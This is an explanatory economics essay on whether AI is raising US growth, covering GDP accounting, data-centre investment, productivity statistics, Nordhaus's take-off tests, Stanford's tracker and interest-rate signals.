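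GDP adds up an economy's consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracts imports. A payment for AI can therefore add its full amount to GDP, a small part of it, or nothing.

| What happens | How the accounts treat it | Immediate effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household pays $240 a year for a chatbot | Consumption | +$240 |
| A foreign firm pays an American AI company $100 | Export | +$100 |
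| An AI company pays its researchers $100 to develop a model | Investment in research | +$100 |
| A cloud company buys $100 of servers, $90 of them from abroad | Investment of $100, imports of $90 | +$10 |
| A law firm pays $100 for AI and charges its clients the same as before | Intermediate input | None |
| Someone uses a free chatbot | Missing | None |

The law firm's $100 AI purchase doesn't directly raise GDP, because it adds as much to the firm's costs as to the AI company's sales. If AI lets the firm take on more clients, the extra fees raise GDP, but they are counted as legal services. Most AI production is an intermediate input of this kind, which is why Korinek and McKelvey proposed their separate measure, AI GDP.

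The US national accounts do not report AI separately. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), by two economists at the agency that compiles the accounts, compares industries that use a lot of AI with the rest. Productivity grew much faster in the AI-intensive industries after 2021, but the results were weaker when the economists changed the year in which they assumed AI had become widespread. The data end in 2023, when about 4% of firms reported using AI, so AI can hardly explain much of the difference.

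### What the data-centre boom adds

AI is most visible in GDP as investment. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much this spending has raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, because about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The accompanying rise in share prices made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%.

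Furman leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so these figures measure spending on AI, not the value it produces. A new data centre adds the same amount to GDP in the year it is built whether or not customers later use it.

The 0.3% is also a one-off gain in the level of GDP, spread over a little more than two years, so it raised yearly growth by less than 0.15 percentage points. Only rising investment can keep adding to growth. If the extra spending stays at 1.6% of GDP, as Furman expects it to be at the end of 2026, the effect levels off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the spending grows by another 0.5% of GDP every year, the effect reaches 0.7%. If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year, even if AI were no less useful.

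Data centres also add to GDP once they open and sell services. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculate that sales from new AI data centres could soon contribute about as much to GDP as the investment did. They assume that the new centres will be as busy as existing ones and that prices will hold. Those sales would be better evidence of value than the investment, because customers would be paying for the output.

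### The latest productivity figures

Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. So far, productivity growth has recovered from a slow decade to roughly its long-run average.

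Labor productivity growth swings widely from quarter to quarter. It was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), 1.8% in the fourth (FloorDaily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026) and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The strong third quarter of 2026 came with a large build-up of inventories, or unsold goods, which the economist James Hamilton identifies as the main difference from the previous quarter (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026).

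The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes three scheduled estimates for each quarter and may revise them again later. Its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the first estimate for the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) gives the change to total factor productivity (TFP) for 2024.

| Measure | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
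|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, first quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Labour productivity, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Labour productivity, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Labour productivity, yearly average since the end of 2019 (as of March 2026) | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP in private business, 2024 | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The fourth revision lowered the agency's initial estimate of hours worked but left output up to the third quarter of 2025 unchanged.

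Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, so it is closer to what a new technology should improve. TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), down from 1.5% in 2024 and slightly below its average of 0.9% since 1987. Of the 2.2% rise in labour productivity in 2025, about 0.9 percentage points came from more capital per hour worked and 0.4 from a more skilled workforce.

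Much of the rise in labour productivity may therefore come from firms buying more equipment, including AI equipment. Firms may also be working their staff and machines harder, which raises measured productivity without any better technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series that corrects for this. In its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP rises by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but falls by 0.4% after the correction. The correction is itself an estimate, and the quarterly version omits some refinements. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent boom also disappears after an adjustment for hours.

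The timing also counts against AI as the main cause of the pickup in productivity growth. Output per hour has grown by 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 (San Francisco Fed, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, 2026), but very few firms used generative AI in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, Federal Reserve Board, 2026) concludes that the pickup mostly reflects earlier factors and that AI's effect on total productivity is still small. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but AI adoption explains little of the overall change.

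The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% probability that the economy is in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. The most hopeful reading of this gap is that it resembles 1996, when labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP early in the computer boom. But that comparison rests on one past boom, and heavy investment would open the same gap even if the equipment turned out to be a poor purchase.

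### The productivity J-curve

Weak TFP growth during an investment boom may be a sign that firms are reorganising. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology requires a lot of spending on new processes, training and business models. This spending creates lasting assets that national accounts mostly leave out. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first, because the work of building these assets does not count as output, and too high later, when firms benefit from the assets but they do not count as capital.

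In a made-up economy, 100 workers each produce one unit a year. Some of them spend several years reorganising their firms, and each year that one person spends reorganising adds half a unit to yearly output from the next year on.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Growth | Output including reorganisation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 98 | −2.0% | 100 | 0.0% |
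| 3 | 4 | 97 | −1.0% | 101 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 99 | 2.1% | 103 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 103 | 4.0% | 105 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 0 | 106 | 2.9% | 106 | 1.0% |
| 7 | 0 | 106 | 0.0% | 106 | 0.0% |

Measured productivity growth climbs from −2% to 4% in three years, which looks like a sharp acceleration. If we count the reorganising work as investment, valued at its labour cost, growth never exceeds 2%. If we also count its later benefits as capital services, total factor productivity (TFP) does not change. The upswing ends soon after the reorganisation does, so a few years of rising growth after a slump are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

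Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the missing assets from share prices, on the theory that investors pay extra for firms that have reorganised well. When they counted the assets that went with computers and software, the level of US TFP in 2017 was about 16% above the official figure. The method would be risky for AI today, since it would count a stock market bubble as successful reorganisation.

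People can also use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing figure. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) likewise expects the gains to take time and further investment, but a technology that wastes money produces the same early dip. Only the later results of firms that reorganised can show whether the dip came from useful investment or from waste.

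### From faster tasks to more output

Productivity statistics measure output, whereas most studies of AI measure tasks, and large gains on tasks can lead to much smaller gains in output. Software is the best-documented case. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

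AI can speed up coding much more than it increases software releases. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the time needed for each release, and the rest goes to other work, such as design, review and testing. If AI makes only the coding 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30%. Even if coding became instant, releases would rise by only 56%. The extra releases may also add little value if users have no more time to try new software.

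*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was usable, but weaker evidence of extra value, because developers with a target can split their work into smaller changes or take on less important jobs.

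Pay and working hours offer another check. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with official records of earnings and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, yet AI had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers may have used the time for other tasks, or their employers and customers may have kept the gains. The Danish data cover the period before agents spread. In newer American research, Carollo and colleagues report small and mixed effects on the labour market, with some sign of an impact on workers early in their careers.

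The time American workers report saving with AI gives a rough upper limit on its effect on productivity so far. These savings rose by about 0.6% of all work hours in the year to early 2026. If workers had turned all of that extra time into equally valuable output, it would have added about 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth that year. Time lost to checking, waiting or less useful work reduces this figure, although better-quality work could raise it.

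### Could the statistics be missing the gains?

Economists had a similar argument about smartphones and the internet. US productivity growth fell sharply after 2004, and some observers suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of digital technology. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested this in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They found large errors in the prices of computer hardware, but these errors existed before the slowdown too, and had a larger effect then because America made more of its own hardware. Correcting them therefore made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger.

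Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) compares the output lost to the slowdown with estimates of what users gained from the internet. Without the slowdown, US output would have been at least $2.7 trillion a year higher, and even the largest estimate of users' gains was less than a third of that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology a country used or produced.

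Syverson's first test is easy to repeat for AI. The estimated consumer surplus from generative AI rose by $56 billion in the eight months to March 2026, so including it in GDP would raise annual US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. That is large compared with AI's probable effect on productivity so far, but far too small for a general take-off to be missing from the GDP statistics.

When businesses buy AI as an intermediate input, errors in its price largely cancel out in GDP. If statisticians miss an improvement in the AI that a law firm buys, they underestimate the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount. Measured TFP is then too low in the AI industry and too high in the legal industry, but the total is about right. Statisticians leave the gain out of GDP only if they also overlook an improvement in the legal service. This is one reason to treat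 Korinek and McKelvey's figures for missing growth as an upper bound.

Measurement may still become a bigger problem as AI spreads. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by Jerry Hausman, which found that the official index of telephone prices rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones. An error of that size lowers measured growth in real consumption by less than 0.05 percentage points if it affects 2% of consumer spending, but by almost half a point if it affects a fifth. If the error grew like this as AI spread, it could hide an acceleration.

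### How long it takes to detect a half-point rise

Suppose productivity growth has averaged 1.5% a year and AI raises it to 2%. If yearly growth rates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of s points, the average over n years has a standard error of s/√n. Half a point then equals two standard errors when:

n = (2s/0.5)² = 16s²

In the San Francisco Fed's figures, quarterly growth in labour productivity ranged from 0.1% to 4.6% in the year to mid-2026. Scatter of that size averages out to about 1 point over a full year, and a longer record that includes recessions gives something closer to 1.5. The table shows how many years of data a test needs:

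| Rise in growth | s = 1: two standard errors | s = 1: 80% chance of detection | s = 1.5: two standard errors | s = 1.5: 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 | 32 | 36 | 71 |
| 1 point | 4 | 8 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

These figures assume we know the old average exactly. If we estimate it from the 12 years between 2007 and 2019, two standard errors of that average alone are 0.58 points when s = 1, so no amount of new data could confirm a half-point rise by this standard.

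Some shocks, however, are temporary. If output per hour is unusually high in a recession because firms lay off their least productive workers, it tends to fall back afterwards. If every shock disappeared within a year, and yearly growth rates had a scatter of 1.4 points, it would take about 6 years of data to detect a half-point rise in growth, compared with 32 if every shock were permanent. The real figure is between the two.

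Super-exponential growth is harder to detect than a single rise in the growth rate. With s = 1 and lasting shocks, if the growth rate climbs by 0.1 percentage points every year, the trend takes 17 years to reach two standard errors. If it climbs by 0.5 points every year, this takes 6 years, and by then growth is 2.5 points higher than at the start.

Even the computer boom was hard to recognise at the time, although labour productivity grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, more than twice the rate of the following two decades. When the San Francisco Fed ran its model on data that ended in 1997, it found that a high-growth period was increasingly likely but still far from certain. Economists did not agree on how much computers had contributed until the early 2000s, about 13 years after Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

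## Economy-wide tests for a take-off in growth

Confirming a change in growth from productivity data can take decades, but a take-off should affect other economic series as well. If machines were taking over production, their owners would receive a growing share of income, and firms would own more computers and software relative to other assets. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested for several such changes to see whether the US economy was heading for an explosion in growth, defined as growth of more than 20% a year. Nordhaus revised the paper in 2017 and published it in 2021, still concluding that no such explosion was near.

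### Nordhaus's six tests

The tests come from a simple growth model in which machines improve by 10% a year, the workforce stays the same size, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 1.25. Output in the model grows as follows:

growth rate of output = capital share × (rate at which machines improve + growth rate of the stock of machines) + labour share × growth rate of the workforce

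If the stock of machines grows by 5% a year, output grows by 6% a year when the capital share is 40% and by 12% when it is 80%. Because the elasticity is above 1, the capital share keeps rising as machines improve, so growth speeds up even though the pace of innovation stays constant. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* highlights this feature. In the simulation by Nordhaus (2017), growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Wages also grow by 200% a year in year 80, even though almost all income goes to the owners of machines.

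Nordhaus turned the model into six tests and applied them to US data:

| Test | Reason | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise a shortage of workers eventually limits output | Earlier studies, and business statistics for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | A take-off consists of faster growth | TFP by decade since 1890 | Negative |
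| The capital share is rising | Machines earn more as they do more of the work | National accounts for 1948–2015 | Positive |
| The capital-to-output ratio is rising faster and faster | Machines multiply more quickly than output | Private capital since 1960, adjusted for quality | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Firms buy more of the capital that improves fastest | Market value of private assets | Positive |
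| Official figures miss a growing amount of productivity growth | Measurement errors could hide a take-off | TFP by industry for 1987–2014 | Negative |

The model depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and the ambiguous evidence for this is a serious gap. Published estimates ranged from 0.7 for US manufacturing to 1.25 in an international study. Nordhaus's own estimate for the US was 1.08 when he assumed that technical progress favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias. The rising capital share could therefore reflect either easy substitution or technology that favoured capital.

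The test for missing growth works because unmeasured improvements in computers raise the measured TFP of the industries that buy them. Nordhaus looked for this pattern across industries and found that only computer and electronics manufacturing stood out, with TFP growth of 8% a year. There was no general acceleration elsewhere.

The same check doesn't work for products that households buy, because no later industry uses them and so the error can't appear in another industry's figures. Consumer purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. If official figures understated their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus considered an upper bound, measured total growth would be 0.25 points too low. The 2017 draft gives 0.025 points because of an arithmetic error, but even 0.25 points is small compared with the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004.

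Nordhaus also asked whether growth could speed up because consumers shift their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell most lost a little of their share. This slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year.

### Turning trends into dates

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends to estimate how far away a take-off was. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share passes 80%. The actual share was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the period used to measure the trend. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

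These dates depend on the assumption that the trends will not speed up, which is the point in dispute. If the yearly rise in the capital share itself grew by 5% a year, the share would go from 40% to 80% in 34 years instead of 85. Nordhaus called the projection primitive, and it is best read as a measure of how slowly the share was rising in 2015.

The 80% threshold also depends on his particular model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models a more sudden change. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. The capital share is then only 55%, so a test that requires 80% would miss the take-off.

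Their scenario suggests that the speed at which the capital share rises is a better test. In the scenario, the share rises by 15 points in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's data. A rise of half a point a year continues an old pattern, but a rise of three or four points in a single year would be hard to explain without some large change in production or prices.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

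In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI indicators that includes an updated version of Nordhaus's exercise. It first appeared as the Takeoff Tracker, and the lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July. As Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains, the lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital) and dropped the others:

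- **Elasticity of substitution.** Regular, consistent estimates are hard to produce and to interpret.
- **Capital-to-output ratio.** It could move either way. Firms may install a great deal of AI equipment before it raises output much, which pushes the ratio up. Later, each machine may produce more and more, which pushes it down.
- **Missing productivity growth.** Nobody publishes regular estimates of growth that official statistics leave out. The lab hopes to add this later through its work on GDP-B, the measure that counts the benefits of free services.

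Dropping the capital-to-output ratio as a test was sensible even under Nordhaus's model. Once workers contribute little to production, output in the model is proportional to the quality-adjusted stock of machines, so the ratio of that stock to output stops rising when growth is fastest.

The lab added output growth, interest rates, energy use and a measure of capital's role along the whole supply chain, which makes twelve indicators in all. It rates each one as follows:

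1. Convert each share s into ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. Growth rates stay as they are.
2. Fit a straight line to the data from about 1997 to 2019. The model of the errors lets a high value in one period carry over into the next.
3. Use the fitted model to simulate many alternative histories, and refit the line to each. This allows for uncertainty about the original line.
4. Simulate values after 2019 for each history, on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and has been flat since.
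5. Compare the average of the latest year of real data with the same average in the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a take-off, and one from the 80th to the 95th as mild. Values at or below the 20th percentile count against a take-off, and the rest are neutral.

The July 2026 ratings were:

| Indicator | Rating | What the lab observed |
|---|---|---|
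| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Capital share | Strong | Long rise continues |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
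| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below an earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D assets | Mild | Rising again since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Long rise continues |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Fluctuates around its average |
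| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its average |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. Phil Trammell, a project member, commented in the June version that there was still little evidence of a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data. In July, the Federal Reserve also found limited signs of broad change in output and the labour market.

Only the interest-rate rating changed between the June and July versions, from neutral to mild. The lab's comment stayed the same, so the rate probably just drifted past the 80th percentile. Even a higher reading could have other explanations. In September, Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) used a chart from earlier research to question whether real interest rates and growth move together in practice as they do in simple models.

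### What the ratings are worth

The two strong ratings, for the capital share and for software and R&D, are the least informative, because Nordhaus had already found both rising in data that ended by 2015, long before generative AI. The lab's method gives high ratings to such trends by design. Suppose that some share rose by 0.3 points a year from 1997 for reasons unrelated to AI, stood at 38% in 2010 and kept rising at the same pace. If yearly averages have a standard deviation of 1 point around the 2010 level, the 95th percentile is about 39.6%. The share would rate as strong in 2026, at 42.8%, but it would also have rated as strong in 2020, at 41%.

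The lab chose this design for two reasons. It wanted to count the persistence of a trend as evidence, on the grounds that a take-off would require the capital share to keep rising. It also wanted to avoid false alarms from falling series. The share of information equipment, for example, fell from 2000 to 2015 and then recovered, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). If the lab had extended the downward trend to the present, a series that merely stopped falling would look like a breakthrough. Holding the trend flat avoids this, but it makes a rising series look like a breakthrough when it merely continues its old trend. A fairer test of acceleration would require a rising series to exceed its old trend and a falling one to return to its old level.

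The capital share has further weaknesses as evidence of automation. In Nordhaus's data it covers all income that isn't pay for employees, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed. Some economists attribute much of its rise to measurement problems or housing. It can also rise without any new machines, because firms with little competition charge more. A company like Nvidia could raise the share through its profit margins before AI had become profitable for its customers.

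Nearly all the other positive ratings are for inputs, which show how much firms spend on AI, not what they gain from it. The measures closest to value, output growth and the two kinds of productivity growth, are all rated neutral.

Counting ratings can also mislead. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would still have a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating, so we would expect 2.4 such ratings out of twelve. Six or more would occur only about 2% of the time if the indicators were independent. But software appears in two of the shares, and data centres raise both electricity use and the stock of computers, so the six ratings amount to fewer than six separate pieces of evidence.

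Even a strong rating for output growth would not show that growth was super-exponential, because a single lasting jump from 2% to 6% a year would also be rated strong. Strong is the highest rating on the scale, so growth of 6% and growth of 20% get the same rating.

The one-year average also delays the result. In the same example, the average would be 3% after one quarter, 4% after two and 5% after three. If yearly growth normally varies around 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95th percentile is about 4.5%, so a strong rating takes three quarters even though growth has tripled. Publication lags add to the delay, and the tracker's monthly updates cannot shorten them. The lag is especially long for the asset shares, because the official figures on business assets come out once a year.

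### How big a jump would count

Past accelerations give a scale for judging a change in growth. Income per person in Britain grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. People who expect explosive growth from AI often cite this fifteenfold rise. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, argues that the comparison exaggerates how unusual the change was. Yearly growth was so erratic before the Industrial Revolution that single years at ten times the average were fairly common, and such years are much rarer now. Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against the usual year-to-year variation in growth, and finds that by that measure an equally large change today would raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8% a year.

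A change of that size would be easy to miss. It would add 0.8 points to the long-run US growth rate in income per person of about 2% a year. With a scatter of 1.5 points, Stanford's method would give output growth a mild or strong rating in only about four years out of ten. Clancy could have chosen a different measure, however. Steadier growth makes a given acceleration easier to detect, but it doesn't obviously make a large one less likely.

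A simpler test may be enough to detect the much larger jumps in growth that some technologists predict. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, fitted a textbook forecasting model to quarterly US growth since late 2020. It calculated a range for each quarter up to the end of 2027 that should contain the result 99% of the time. One quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the range, but a quarter at 5% would not. The model could therefore distinguish ordinary growth from the double-digit growth that Elon Musk predicted would come within 12 to 18 months, but not from the growth above 5% that an OpenAI employee predicted for 2027.

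The test is less strict than its 99% range suggests, because it covers nine quarters. Even if the model were right and the quarters independent, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one quarter landed above its range. Recoveries from recessions and pandemics can also produce a quarter of 10% growth, so the cause would need checking. Still, the author published the test before the results came in, and older forecasts suggest that this is good practice. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would let the economy grow faster than 3.5% a year. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded that in only two years, 2004 and 2021.

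### Can the data show a take-off before it begins?

In an online discussion of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a commenter objected that economic data may give no warning of a take-off. If AI started to improve itself rapidly only after crossing some threshold, Nordhaus's tests would come out negative until it crossed that threshold.

Stanford's researchers reply that they deliberately chose direct measures of economic impact, because the effects of any real transformation must eventually appear there. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is already transforming the economy and the statistics will never show it, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a warning. In the same project's June research note, Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, warns against relying on lagging indicators, and most of the twelve measures are lagging indicators.

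How early a take-off would show up in the data depends on how it happens. In Nordhaus's model, machines gradually replace workers, and the capital share rises for decades before growth explodes. He expected "warning signals" that would leave people time to adapt. But if AI systems take over research first, there may be no such warning, since the capital share can stay flat while only research is automated.

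Even a smooth acceleration could leave little time to respond. In the earlier example of an economy whose AI part triples every year, total growth climbs from 3.6% in year two to 16% in year five. If growth normally varies by 1.5 percentage points around 3%, the output indicator is neutral in year two, mild in year three and strong in year four. The strong rating is published in year five, when growth is already 16%. A neutral rating today is therefore evidence that a take-off has not begun, but only weak evidence about growth the year after next.

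### Following a dollar through the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share could in principle give an earlier warning, because it looks for one industry that can run without people instead of waiting for the whole economy to change. It measures how much of a dollar spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital, after counting all the suppliers:

network-adjusted share = capital income per dollar of sales + sum over inputs of (spending on the input per dollar of sales × the input's own network-adjusted share)

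Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker keeps $30 as capital income, pays $30 in wages and buys $40 of parts. The parts supplier keeps $20, pays $10 in wages and buys $10 of materials, and the materials supplier keeps $8 and pays $2 in wages. Capital receives $30 + $20 + $8 = $58, so the robot's network-adjusted capital share is 58%. The maker's own accounts would give 50%, because the maker keeps $30 of the $60 of value it adds.

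A share close to 100% would mean that almost no human work went into a product at any stage. If the product were also the equipment needed to make more of itself, the number of workers would no longer limit growth. The rate of growth would then depend on how quickly the equipment could reproduce itself. *AI industrial takeoff*, a series of posts on LessWrong, estimates the maximum rate using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

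Stanford tracks the highest capital share of any industry as well as the share for electronics, because a take-off could start in a single industry and computers are among the products it would most likely need. An early rise in the electronics share would be stronger evidence of a take-off than the same rise in the capital share of the whole economy, which housing and mining can also affect.

A high share wouldn't prove that such a loop existed. Companies that rent out buildings, for example, pay little in wages, but buildings don't construct other buildings. A calculation that follows only current purchases also leaves out the wages of the people who built the factories, because a factory counts as an investment. High profit margins raise the share too. The difference between 97% and 100% could also matter a great deal, because a few tasks that always need people can hold back everything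 else, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model.

So far the measure shows no movement towards a self-reproducing industry. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling despite the boom in AI chips, and the highest share in any industry is still below its peak from earlier this century.

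## Signals from investment and financial markets

Output and income statistics describe the past. Bond and share prices depend on what investors expect, so a coming acceleration could move them years before it affected GDP. Spending on chips and data centres also reflects expectations, because companies pay for them before the revenue arrives. But all of these signals also depend on things other than expectations about AI.

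### What interest rates imply about growth

The best-developed argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, reason that people who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Borrowers then have to offer a higher rate to attract savings. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

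real interest rate = impatience + curvature × expected growth of consumption per person

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future merely because it comes later. Curvature measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If it is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Chow and colleagues use an impatience of 1% and a curvature of 1 in their example. With expected growth of 10% a year, the real rate would then be 11%. Economists disagree about the curvature, and it makes a large difference:

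| Expected growth per year | Curvature 0.5 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). With a curvature of 1, that corresponds to expected growth of 1.9% a year, close to the long-run American average. Taken at face value, the yield implies that investors expect growth far below 10% a year over the next decade.

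A small chance of a take-off would raise the yield only slightly, however. Suppose investors think there is a one-in-ten chance of 10% annual growth for the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2%. With the same impatience and curvature, the ten-year yield rises only from 3.0% to 3.6%. A 50% chance would raise it to 6.2%. This is below 7%, the midpoint of the yields for the two growth rates, because people value a bond's payment most in the futures where they are poorer.

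Yields at different maturities are more useful for testing acceleration. If investors expect 2% growth for ten years and 10% for the next ten, the ten-year yield stays at 3% while the twenty-year yield is 7%. Fast but steady growth would raise both yields equally.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates by comparing professional forecasts of ten-year growth with real rates in many countries. When forecasts rose by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, and the link was positive in every version of the test. At that slope, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise today's yield by about 4 points, to roughly 7%. But changes in forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues also dropped cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, so an 8-point rise is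 far outside what they observed.

Expectations of faster growth may not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one form of this objection: if growth keeps bringing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable even to the rich, and rates need not rise. Their own argument also implies that expecting a disaster would raise rates, because people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save. A 3% yearly risk of extinction would raise the real rate by about 3 points, as much as 3 points of extra growth would. A very high rate would therefore suggest that investors expect something drastic, but not necessarily an increase in AI's value.

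### Other reasons for high or low rates

In January 2023, when long-term real rates were low, Chow and colleagues first argued that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. The ten-year real yield has since risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.9%. If higher growth expectations explained the whole rise, and each extra point of expected growth raised real yields by 0.53 points, investors would now expect growth to be about 2.5 points faster than they did then.

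Several things other than AI could have caused this year's rise in Treasury yields. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields since February 2026 has been in real rates, not expected inflation. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports three estimates that attribute much of this year's rise to expected short-term rates. These estimates don't rule out AI, since a central bank might keep rates high because an AI boom was overheating the economy.

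The investment boom can also raise rates directly. Companies that build data centres borrow from the same pool of savings as everyone else, and the insurer MetLife describes an "upward tug on real interest rates" from the boom. Rates could therefore rise because of AI spending even if the spending proved wasteful, and then fall again when it stopped. Government deficits can raise rates in the same way.

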